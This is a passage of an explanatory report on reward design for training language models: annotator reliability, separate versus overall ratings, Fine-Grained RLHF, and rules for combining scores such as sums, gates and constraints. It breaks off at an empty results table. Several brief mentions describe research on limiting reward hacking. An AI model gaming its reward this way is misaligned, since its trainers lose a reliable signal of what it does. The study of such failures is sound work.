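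People don't always repeat their own overall verdicts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the usual method assumes annotators already have a preference before they are asked, which is truer of some questions than others. Nobody in the three-day test repeated judgements on single criteria, so those may be just as unstable.

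### The halo effect

Asking people to rate several qualities separately doesn't guarantee that they will judge each one independently. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the halo effect, in which a person's overall impression of something influences their ratings of its particular qualities. A reader who finds a notice charming may also rate it as clearer and more accurate than it is.

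Hosking and colleagues found signs of this with a test meant to catch inattentive annotators. They sometimes showed a reply that the same model had written to a different request. Such a reply is irrelevant but no less accurate, and annotators had been instructed to pass correct but irrelevant information on factuality. Yet they marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these replies.

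Checking for specific errors also influences the overall verdict. Some annotators gave an overall score after checking for a list of errors, and their scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. A checklist therefore improves the overall verdict only if it contains the right items.

Correlated ratings don't prove a halo, because good texts tend to be good in several ways at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tries to measure the correlation left after accounting for real differences between essays. For trained human graders, that correlation was between 0 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. When the same graders' scores were analyzed together with model judges' scores, the figures rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. Because the estimates depend so much on the method, a direct test is more useful. The library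 could put the wrong opening date in a warm notice, tell readers about the mistake, and see whether their ratings for warmth fall.

### What essay graders found

Researchers on writing assessment call one overall score holistic and a set of separate scores analytic. Many schools use analytic scoring, but the education scholar Royce Sadler argued in notes for a keynote that its theoretical backing is weak and that it often produces unsound judgements. He contrasted it with judging the whole work first and explaining the judgement afterwards. The argument is that a text can be better or worse than its parts suggest. For example, a notice can have a greeting, short sentences and friendly verbs and still feel cold.

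Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, tested whether graders can do both. Experienced teachers scored 257 essays by pupils aged roughly 11 to 14, on a six-point scale, for overall quality and for six attributes. Some gave the overall score first and some gave it last. Other teachers gave only one kind of score. These are some of the averages:

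| Score | Attributes first | Overall first | One kind only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Voice | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.04 |
| Conventions (grammar, spelling) | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

Teachers who scored the attributes first gave higher marks for everything except conventions. Singer and LeMahieu suggest that these teachers looked for evidence of achievement, and that going through the attributes one by one gave them more chances to find it. Scoring conventions mostly means spotting errors, which leaves less room for generosity. One teacher, who gave the overall score first, said she wanted her two kinds of score to match, which is how a halo effect would arise.

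However, only six teachers scored the attributes first. The statistical test treats the 257 essays as independent evidence, so it can't rule out that those six were more lenient. Asking for the overall verdict first is still the safer order, because it takes no extra work and gave almost the same average as asking for that verdict alone.

In some respects the single score did just as well. Pairs of graders came within a point of each other on 94% of essays when they gave only an overall score, and on 91% of scores when they gave only the attributes. The average of the six attribute scores was 2.81, close to the overall average of 2.79. Holistic graders also worked much faster. Based on these results, a designer who needs only a general ranking of essays has little reason to collect six scores.

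### When separate ratings are more reliable

Research on other kinds of judgement gives more support to separate scores. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, asked people at conferences to rate talks either once overall or on five criteria. Raters using the five criteria agreed more in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of those. Separate ratings also produced higher agreement for posters, but the difference was not significant. Part of the advantage may be arithmetic, since combining five ratings partly cancels their random errors.

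In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) tested how well people's ratings of colleges matched their own direct comparisons of those colleges. Separate ratings, once combined, matched the comparisons better than overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. Participants in all three experiments still preferred to give one overall rating. The researchers suspected that an overall rating makes it easier to include appealing but illegitimate considerations. Their last experiment, on job applicants, gave this some support, because participants generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant information when they gave separate ratings.

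Annotators of chatbot replies also agree more when they judge qualities separately. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), they agreed on 69.00% of judgements about which reply was more helpful and 66.53% of those about safety, but only 61.65% of those about which was better overall. Helpfulness and safety often conflict, and annotators may settle the conflict differently. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) collected both separate and overall labels for the same answers, and models trained on the separate labels did better on both helpfulness and safety. Those models also used a training method designed for separate labels, so the improvement can't be attributed to the labels alone.

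People agree most when the questions are concrete. For *Consultation Checklists* (2022), people judged medical notes item by item, recording whether each fact was present, correct and important. They agreed far more than annotators in an earlier study who had counted errors, although the two studies used different data. By contrast, five people who had compared versions of scientific texts for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) told interviewers that most of the questions, except those about clarity, were hard because they were subjective. Splitting "good writing" into authenticity, trustworthiness and excitement still leaves people judging matters of taste.

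### Fine-Grained RLHF

Training on human judgements is often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known early attempt to use separate judgements is Fine-Grained RLHF, from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). Earlier work had trained separate reward models but combined their scores into one reward for the whole reply. In Fine-Grained RLHF, annotators marked where each error occurred, and the model received its rewards at those places.

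The task was to answer factual questions from Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. The researchers first trained a small model, T5-large, on 1,000 example answers. Annotators then marked errors of three types in its answers to other questions, and the researchers trained one reward model for each type:

| Error type | Unit of text scored | Output of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | +1 if clean, −1 if not |
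| False or unverifiable | Sentence | +1 if clean, −1 if not |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A number on an open scale |

Annotators seldom agreed on where an error began and ended. They agreed much better on whether a sentence contained one, so the researchers used sentences as the unit of annotation.

The reward at each token t is

reward at t = Σₖ wₖ × Rₖ(segment ending at t) − β × log(p(t) / p₀(t))

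Here Rₖ is the reward model for error type k and wₖ is its weight. If no segment of that type ends at token t, its term is zero. The last part is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In it, p and p₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting models assign to the token. The main weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

Suppose an answer has two short sentences, both relevant, with a false date in the second and a completeness score of 0.2. Leaving out the drift penalty, the first sentence gets a reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the second gets 0.3 − 0.5 + (0.3 × 0.2) = −0.14. A single reward at the end, 0.66 if it equalled the sum, would not show that the error was in the second sentence. The training algorithm, PPO, can use the difference between the two sentences' rewards because it estimates an advantage for every token, whereas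 ordinary GRPO gives every token in the reply the same advantage.

### What the separate labels cost

The same annotators also gave overall preferences. Either task took about six minutes per question, but in that time an annotator either marked and corrected one answer or compared four answers, producing six preferences. The researchers conclude that detailed feedback takes no more time, which is true per question but not per answer. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking a pair of replies for errors, twice the £0.30 they paid for rating the pair overall.

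The researchers report higher agreement on each type of error than on overall preference, but give no figure for overall preference. Two annotators agreed on 83% of judgements about relevance, 92% about facts and 85% about completeness. These percentages are not corrected for chance. Annotators called about 75% of answers incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa for completeness is therefore about 0.6, which is respectable but less impressive than the raw 85%.

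### What the model learned

The team trained one model on the three rewards and another on a reward model built from the overall preferences. The reward models for the three error types then scored both models' answers to test questions:

| Training | Relevant segments | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Plus overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
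| Plus three separate rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

This comparison is biased towards the separate rewards, because the models that supplied them are also the graders. Human judgements of 200 test questions are better evidence, and they also favour the separate rewards. Annotators found fewer errors of both marked types in answers from the model trained on separate rewards. They rated its answers more complete than those of the preference-trained model in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. On overall quality, it won 61 comparisons and lost 49 (30.5% to 24.5%), a difference that could be chance. Still, the preference-trained model had no advantage even on overall quality, the judgement its reward model had learned to predict.

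Separate rewards also gave the designer a control that a single preference score doesn't have. The team changed only the weight on relevance:

| Relevance weight | Relevant segments | Factual sentences | Completeness score | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

The three rewards compete. Background from the passages makes an answer more complete, and more factual if the model copies it closely, but the relevance model often counts it as padding. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages and its average length reached 179. Without the factual reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made more things up. During normal training, relevance rose for about 250 steps, then fell as completeness recovered. These results don't show which balance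 is right, so whoever sets the weights has to decide.

### Locating errors or separating them?

Fine-Grained RLHF adds information about both where an error is and what kind it is, and the question-answering experiment can't show which matters more. Separating their effects would require a version with three separate scores for the whole answer, or one with a single mixed score after every sentence.

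Another experiment in the paper tests only where in the text rewards are given. The researchers trained GPT-2 large to write less toxic text, with an existing toxicity detector as the only source of reward. One version received a single reward for the whole text, and the other received a reward after each sentence equal to the drop in toxicity since the previous one. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant, so the versions differ mainly in when the reward arrives. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, and the sentence version also stayed more fluent. The researchers tuned the drift penalty separately for each version, but the location of the rewards by itself seems to help considerably.

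The evidence for separating error types is less direct. The completeness reward model and the overall-preference model both score whole answers and have the same architecture. The completeness model identified the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the preference model identified the preferred answer 57.2% of the time, despite having more than twice as many training pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous. However, the completeness pairs were labeled automatically by comparing answers with the annotators' corrections, and such labels are probably more regular than people's choices. The higher accuracy also doesn't show that a completeness score trains a better model.

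Later developers mostly kept the separate criteria but stopped marking where in a reply each problem occurs. The rubric systems described earlier usually score a complete reply on each criterion, which suits GRPO. The toxicity result suggests that scoring only the complete reply may lose something useful, at least for errors in identifiable sentences, which are easier to locate than a quality such as warmth.

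### From ratings to a reward model

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, combined existing sets of ratings instead of collecting new ones. Their reward model, ArmoRM, learned from eight datasets to predict 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and code readability. The team rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1. Most examples had ratings for only a few attributes, so training ignored the missing ratings. People supplied some of the ratings, but GPT-4 supplied those in UltraFeedback, the largest dataset.

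Most of the attributes rose with verbosity, so any weighted sum of them would have favoured long replies. The team corrected each one:

adjusted score = original score − λ × verbosity score

It chose λ separately for each attribute so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. If λ is 0.5 for helpfulness, half of a reply's verbosity score is subtracted from its helpfulness score. A long reply that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity drops to 0.35, which puts it below a shorter reply that scores 0.7 and 0.4 and drops to 0.5. The correction treats padding and useful detail alike, so it will sometimes penalize a reply that needed its length.

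A small network then reads the prompt and sets the weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. It can put more weight on safety when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and more on correctness when the prompt is a mathematics problem. The final reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores. The designer can inspect the scores and the weights, but the network learned to set the weights from about a million overall preferences, so the weights still reflect the hidden priorities behind those preferences.

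ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the standard reward model that supplied its underlying network. A model more than 40 times ArmoRM's size scored 89.3. The team didn't train a standard model on the same enlarged dataset, so the 5.4-point gain may come from the data as much as from the attributes.

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) had less success with a similar design for generated images. They first predicted attributes such as "distorted", "captivating" and "matches the nouns in the prompt", then combined them to predict how satisfied people were with about 5,000 images. A model trained directly on the satisfaction scores predicted held-out scores better and needed fewer labels. In a second experiment, the researchers built the preferences themselves, so they knew which attributes mattered, and the detailed labels could help.

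A model generated the attribute labels in both experiments, so the first result may partly reflect poor labels. But even with good labels, a model given only the listed attributes can't account for anything else people care about. An overall verdict might include it.

### Letting annotators supply the criteria

Letting people say what mattered to them can reduce that risk. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, started with comments that more than 7,000 annotators had written on pairs of replies, with up to three comments per reply. A language model turned each comment into principles with a yes-or-no answer. For example, a complaint that some code lacked comments became "includes inline comments: no". The model had to quote the words that supported each principle, and the team discarded principles whose quotation didn't match the comment. The team also dropped "partially" fulfilled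 principles, because people mean different things by "partially".

The team then made its biggest cut, keeping a principle only if every other annotator of that reply had mentioned something similar, as measured by a program that compares meanings. This reduced about 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority verdict agreed with the extracted principle and its answer 88.9% of the time.

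The resulting reward model reads a prompt, a reply and one principle, and predicts "yes" or "no". Its reward is log P(yes) − log P(no), so a 90% chance of "yes" gives about 2.2 and an even chance gives 0. The team compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same replies, using two benchmarks that mostly test correctness:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
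| Overall preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| One principle, helpfulness, in training | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Many principles in training, only accuracy in testing | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Many principles in training, a suitable one in testing | 83.6 | 76.3 |

For each category of question, the testers told the model in the last row which principle to apply, but they gave no such hint to the preference model in the first row, so part of the last row's lead isn't due to better training. When the principle was always accuracy, the lead shrank from 5.1 points to 3.4 on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. The larger gains still apply when a designer knows what matters for each prompt and can give the model the same hint.

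The team then used principles to train Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. This raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of general chat ability, from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the preference model raised it to 47.5. The principle-based grader in this experiment reasoned before answering and the preference model did not, so the comparison overstates what the principles contributed.

The consensus filter is a drawback for matters of taste, because three people who comment freely may mention different things even if they would agree when asked. If one reader praises a notice's warmth and the other two mention only its dates, the filter removes warmth, though nobody disputed it. Asking all three about warmth would have shown whether they agreed.

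In *Omni-Reward* (2025), annotators first write criteria for a prompt, and three people then say which reply is better by each criterion. The work is demanding. Three doctoral students did all of it, and the team discarded 23% of the examples for invalid criteria and then 15% for conflicting preferences. The library could use the same format with less work because its criteria are already known.

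## Combining the scores: sums, gates and constraints

Once every notice has four check results and a warmth score, the library needs a rule that combines them into one reward. The rule determines whether the model can make up for failing one criterion by doing well on another. Depending on the rule, the charming notice C can earn as much as the correct notice A or nothing.

### The weighted sum

The simplest rule multiplies each score s by a weight w and adds up the results:

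reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose the library gives the share of checks passed a weight of w and warmth a weight of 1 − w. With equal weights, B scores 0.825, A and C score 0.75 each, and D scores 0.225. B wins even though it has either a wrong fact or too many words.

A weighted sum assumes a fixed exchange rate between criteria. Each check is a quarter of the checks score, so at equal weights one failed check lowers the total as much as a 0.25 drop in warmth. B fails one more check than A but scores 0.4 higher on warmth, so it ranks above A. A overtakes B once the weight on checks exceeds about 0.62, and C ranks first if that weight is below about 0.29. Above 0.8, even the largest possible difference in warmth can't make up for one failed check.

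The exchange rate is also the same everywhere on the scale. Raising warmth from 0.2 to 0.3 adds as much to the total score as raising it from 0.9 to 1.0, although the first change may make a cold notice acceptable and the second may be too small to notice.

How much a score affects a weighted sum depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds a preference model's score, a factuality score and the share of format constraints met, each with a weight of 1.0. The three count equally only if they vary by similar amounts from reply to reply. Choosing replies by the sum still worked better than choosing by its parts. On a test where the worse reply broke some constraint, the sum was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% without the constraint checker. This result supports adding checks to a preference score, but it doesn't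 show how to choose the weights.

Training on a sum can also make one criterion worse while the total rises. Lu and Jiang (2026) prove in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that, for small updates, the average score on a criterion rises if its scores covary positively with the combined reward across the model's current replies, and falls if the covariance is negative.

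The library's notices show how the sign can change. If the model writes all four equally often and the weights are equal, the covariance between checks and reward is positive, mostly because D scores badly on everything. Once the model has stopped writing D, the covariance is zero, because A and C tie on reward and B's check score is between theirs. Training then no longer pushes the model to get more facts right. With a weight of only 0.4 on checks, the covariance among A, B and C is negative, and the model would start to get fewer facts right.

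Lu and Jiang trained small models on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using nine established ways of combining the three. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, one method failed to learn, and the other eight improved conciseness and clarity but lowered accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum had this problem. The choice of rule matters, but the choice of model can matter more. Their own method raises a criterion's weight whenever its covariance drops below a target. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reached a final accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.358 for the plain sum, though accuracy still fell from its peak.

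### Balanced replies that no weights select

Suppose readers had given B only 0.7 for warmth. B would still be a reasonable compromise, since it is warmer than A and more accurate than C, but no weights would put it first. A wins if checks get more than half the weight, and C wins if they get less. At exactly half, A and C tie at 0.75 and B scores 0.725.

The Pareto front is the set of options that can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. All three notices are on the front. A weighted sum can select only options on parts of the front that bulge outwards, and the less warm B lies in a dent, or concave region.

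Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this in a game where a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasure is farther away and every step carries a penalty, so each treasure is a different trade-off. Together, these trade-offs form a concave front. They trained with 11 weight settings and repeated everything ten times. In this game and a second one, the results depended heavily on the shape of the front, and the combining rules favoured solutions in certain regions of it.

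A standard reply to this objection is to choose at random among several fixed policies. If the library publishes A half the time and C half the time, its notices average 0.75 on both criteria, which matches the less warm B on checks and beats it on warmth. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes such mixtures and explains that no policy can beat the right mixture on every criterion. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that if policies can be random, weighted sums can find every best trade-off, provided the designer tries all the weights. A language model is a random policy because it samples its replies.

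But a mixture is balanced only on average. Each visitor reads one notice, which is either flat and correct or charming and half wrong. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes two goals that differ in this respect. In the formulas below, u is a function that measures how good a set of scores is, and E is an average over replies:

- scalarised expected returns: u(E[scores])
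- expected scalarised returns: E[u(scores)]

Suppose a notice is only as good as the lower of its two scores, so u equals that score. The mixture of A and C averages 0.75 on both criteria, so the first formula gives it 0.75, which is higher than the 0.7 for the less warm B. But u is only 0.5 for both A and C, so the second formula gives the mixture 0.5, which is lower than B's 0.7.

The guide's example for the second formula is a patient who has only one chance to choose a treatment. Language model replies are usually similar, since a user who gets a wrong date gains nothing from someone else's accurate reply. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) concludes that the front's concave parts matter when the user's utility isn't linear, each outcome counts separately, and the policy should not be random. The first two conditions hold for the library. Its model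 does choose at random, but randomness helps only with averages.

### Is one number enough?

The limits of weighted sums are central to a wider dispute about reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward, a single number received at each step. They argue that a simple reward in a rich environment requires many abilities. A squirrel that minimizes hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to find them again and some social skill to stop others from stealing them. The game-playing program AlphaZero received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it developed openings and tactics that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. The paper discusses multiple goals only briefly, stating that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives,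 trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that most real tasks involve conflicting objectives, which a single number can't fully capture. Their first argument is the one about concave regions. They add that a single number can't represent some preferences, such as a lexicographic ordering, in which the second criterion matters only when options tie on the first. They also argue that separate rewards are the more general case, because a single reward is a list of length one, while turning a longer list into one number discards information.

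Vamplew and colleagues also argue that keeping objectives separate makes it easier to change priorities. The journal version of their paper (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car trained on one reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes expensive, the designers have to redefine the reward and retrain the car. A system that had learned about each factor separately could switch to more economical driving at once. They concede that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation and acquiring knowledge. But even if it could produce general intelligence, they consider the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour unacceptable.

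In designing feedback for a language model, the first argument is a stronger objection to weighted sums than to scalar rewards. A designer can apply any function, linear or not, to a reply's scores and train on the result. This means maximizing expected scalarised returns, which *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) defines as applying the utility function to each complete outcome before averaging. For example, rewarding the lower of two scores yields one number per reply and selects the balanced notice, which no weighted sum could select.

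The argument about lexicographic orderings is also weaker here. It holds when the first criterion can take any value on a continuous scale, but the library's checks can give only five results, from zero passes to four. A weight above 0.8 on the checks is therefore enough to rank notices first by facts and then by warmth.

The argument about flexibility is stronger. If the library keeps separate scores, it can change the rule for combining them and recompute the reward for every reply it has graded. If it kept only the combined number, it would have to grade them all again. The model would still need retraining, since ordinary training teaches it only one trade-off. So although one number per reply can be enough for the training algorithm, the designer may still need the separate scores.

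### Gates

A gate is the plainest rule that isn't linear:

reward = m × (weighted sum), where m = 0 if a required criterion fails and m = 1 otherwise

Using a hard gate assumes that a reply is worthless if it fails a required criterion, however good the rest is. If the library requires all four checks, only A gets any reward. The table compares this gate with two sums and a softer gate. Weights are equal except in the second row.

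| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| Sum, 0.7 on checks | 0.85 | 0.795 | 0.65 | 0.235 |
| Gate on all four checks | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warmth counts only if all checks pass | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

A gate keeps replies with factual errors from being rewarded, but B, which needs one correction, now gets no more reward than D, which needs three. If no reply in a group passes, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This can happen often with a strict gate, especially if the model is weak. If a model passes each of four independent checks half the time, only one reply in 16 passes all four. No reply would pass in about 36% of groups of 16, or in about 77% of groups of four.

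The rule in the last row reduces the waste. The model always earns credit for the checks it passes, but earns credit for warmth only if it passes all of them. It can't make up for a missing fact with warmth, yet B still outranks D, so the model still learns to get more facts right from a group without a perfect notice. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar proposal in GDPO, where some rewards take effect only once others reach a minimum.

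The Huawei system RLR3, from *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, uses a gate with some tolerance. Its rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional. A reply gets zero reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met, meaning they score at least 0.5 but below 1. Additional criteria therefore affect the reward only if the reply passes this gate. Repetition loops, mixed languages and excessive length also reduce the reward to zero.

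Before applying the gate, RLR3 stretches the scores within each group of replies, because a transcription with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9. If some replies are above a set threshold and others are below it, RLR3 spreads their scores from 0 to 1. If all are above it, the scores spread from 0.5 to 1, and if all are below it, from 0 to 0.5. The last rule prevents the best reply in a group of failures from earning full credit.

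Under these formulas, the gate depends partly on the other replies in the group. The best reply in a uniformly poor group gets 0.5, which counts as partly met, so it can still earn a reward for the model to learn from. In a uniformly good group, the worst reply drops to 0.5. If that happens on two essential criteria, its reward is zero, even though it met the threshold on both. The stretching doesn't help when all the replies fail a yes-or-no check, because their scores all stay at zero.

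A gate can also respond to a specific fault. In *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model that answers questions about images earns a weighted sum of rubric items plus credit for the right final answer. Some items describe pitfalls, such as a common hallucination for that image. A confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the other items. The library could likewise cancel all credit for a notice that gives a false safety instruction, but only deduct points from one that is slightly too long.

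None of these rules works well without a reliable verifier. If a checker wrongly fails 5% of correct results and a notice has four independent checks, a strict gate gives no reward to about 19% of perfect notices, while a sum would deduct only part of their credit.

### Thresholds with a moving price

Instead of choosing an exchange rate, a designer can state how much failure is acceptable and let training find the rate. This is constrained optimization. The aim is to maximize one average score, J_R, while keeping the average cost of each fault, J_C, at or below a threshold d. The usual method combines them with a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

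L = J_R − λ × (J_C − d)

The model learns to raise L while a second update adjusts λ:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (J_C − d))

Suppose the library maximizes warmth while allowing at most 5% of notices to fail a check. Each notice has a cost of 1 if it fails any check and 0 otherwise, and λ is the weight on that cost. If 30% of a batch fails, the rate is 25 percentage points over the limit, and λ rises. Once the rate is below 5%, λ falls and warmth counts for more again.

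During each update, λ acts as an ordinary weight. A notice's reward is its warmth, minus λ if the notice fails, so A gets 0.5, B gets 0.9 − λ and C gets 1.0 − λ. C beats A until λ reaches 0.5. Unlike with a weighted sum, the library doesn't need to know that figure in advance, because λ keeps rising while too many notices fail.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses both kinds of weight in one formula. Soft objectives get fixed weights that express preferences, and constrained objectives get multipliers that training adjusts. This fits the library's problem well, since warmth and brevity could be soft objectives and factual accuracy a constrained one.

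Developers have used constraints with language models since at least 2023. Safe RLHF trained a model to be as helpful as possible while limiting harmful replies. Girgis and colleagues recount that Moskovitz and others used constraints to limit reward hacking, in a method they called constrained RLHF. They set thresholds on the separate parts of a composite reward and adjusted the weights during training.

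Girgis and colleagues adapted the approach to GRPO. They recorded each constraint as violated or not, as in the library example, so each threshold was a tolerated failure rate. They also rescaled the multipliers so that all the weights, including the main reward's, added up to 1. In a small test world, they allowed an agent to step on lava or run its battery low only 1% of the time. They found that the multipliers worked well only if they normalized each score separately before combining the scores.

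A constraint works only if the designer can name an acceptable error rate and the model can reach it. If the model can't, λ keeps growing until warmth hardly counts. The guarantee also covers only the average, so a 5% threshold allows one notice in 20 to be wrong, and the model may concentrate those failures on the hardest prompts. A library that can't accept any wrong dates needs a gate, or a program that checks each notice before publication.

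### Rewarding "good on every property"

One weakness of a weighted sum of reward models is that an extreme score on one property can outweigh a poor score on another, because rewards have no upper limit under the Bradley-Terry formula. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, change the scores before adding them.

They first define "good". For each prompt they choose a reference reply, and another reply is good on some property if people would prefer it to the reference. If r is the reply's reward and r_ref is the reference's, Bradley-Terry puts the probability of that at σ(r − r_ref). The new reward for the property is the logarithm of this probability:

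u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgements of the separate properties are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the reply is good on all of them.

The paper's example compares two replies on two properties. The first reply has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property, while the second has a 99% chance on one but only 45% on the other. The original rewards add up to about 4.4 for both replies. After the transformation, the first has a 0.81 probability of being good on both properties and the second has about 0.45, so training favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

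The transformation also reduces the incentive to improve replies that are already good. For example, one reply might beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, a difference few people would notice. With the original rewards and a standard setting of the drift penalty, training makes the second reply about ten times more likely relative to the first. After the transformation, the factor is about 1.01. The new reward rises almost as fast as the old one well below the reference level, but soon flattens above it. The reference level therefore controls how much each property counts, as weights do in a sum. Lowering it for one property makes that property easier to satisfy and shifts the focus of training to the others.

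Wang and colleagues tested the method on Google's PaLM 2, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a reply as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums, and the gap grew as the model moved further from its starting point. It also did better when the researchers skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 replies. Reward hacking is more limited in that setting, so they attribute this advantage to the "and" effect.

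The test suits the method because a win requires success on both properties, which is what the transformation targets. If people would accept a slightly less harmless reply in exchange for a much more helpful one, a weighted sum might serve them better. The grader was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it could share some of the smaller models' errors.

The assumption of independence is also questionable. It requires that, for a given reply, whether someone judges it helpful has no bearing on whether they judge it harmless. The halo effect would violate this. Having separate groups of readers judge each property would make the assumption safer.

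The method is designed for learned scores. If the library treats a failed check as certain, the probability of "good" is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, which makes the rule a strict gate. If the checker is sometimes wrong, the library could assign a failed check a probability of, say, 0.05, which would deduct about 3 from the reward. That penalty is severe, but a notice with one failure would still rank above a similar notice with two.

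### RLMR: a test of four rules

In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several of these options on creative writing at Tencent. The prompts combine qualities such as emotion and originality with fixed requirements, such as a slogan that begins with a given letter and has at most 15 words. A reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons scores the writing. A language model writes a checklist for each prompt and gives the reply a single pass or fail, with a pass only if the reply meets every requirement.

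The team objects to a fixed weighted sum because a reply that breaks the rules can still score above the group's average, and so earn a positive advantage, if it is well written or if most of the group also breaks the rules. In the library's case, suppose the checks return a single overall pass or fail. With equal weights, A scores 0.75, C 0.5, B 0.45 and D 0.1. A rightly comes first, but C is above the average of 0.45, so training makes notices like C more likely.

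RLMR therefore subtracts a penalty, δ, from every reply that fails, and chooses it anew for each group so that all of these replies end up below average. Let n be the number of replies, k the number that fail, S the sum of the original writing scores, and M the highest score among the failures. After the penalty, the group's average is (S − kδ) / n. The best failing reply must be at least γ below that, where γ is a margin that the designer sets:

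M − δ ≤ (S − kδ) / n − γ

Multiplying by n and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (nM + nγ − S) / (n − k)

In the paper's example, three replies have scores that add up to 19, and the one that fails has a score of 8. With a margin of 1, the penalty is (3 × 8 + 3 × 1 − 19) / (3 − 1) = 4, so the failing reply's score drops from 8 to 4 and the average falls from about 6.3 to 5. Training would have reinforced the failing reply without the penalty, but its score is now 1 below average. Of the two replies that pass, the better one scores above 5 and the worse one below 5, so training reinforces only the reply that is both compliant and well written.

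If every reply fails, k equals n and the formula divides by zero. No penalty can put a whole group below its own average. RLMR discards such groups, along with those where all the scores are very high or very low, and draws new prompts.

The dynamic penalty is less strict than a gate in that it puts failing replies below the average but not necessarily below every reply that passes, so a very well-written reply that fails can still outrank a dull one that passes. It also keeps the failing replies in order of writing score. Applied to the library's notices with a margin of 0.1, the penalty is 1.8. A ends up 1.2 above the average, C 0.1 below, B 0.2 below and D 0.9 below. Training would discourage B more than C, although B fails one check and C fails two, because a single pass-or-fail verdict doesn't record how many requirements a reply missed.

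The team trained the same 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B, with each kind of reward. WritingBench and WriteEval measure writing, and the other two tests measure how well a model follows instructions:

| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
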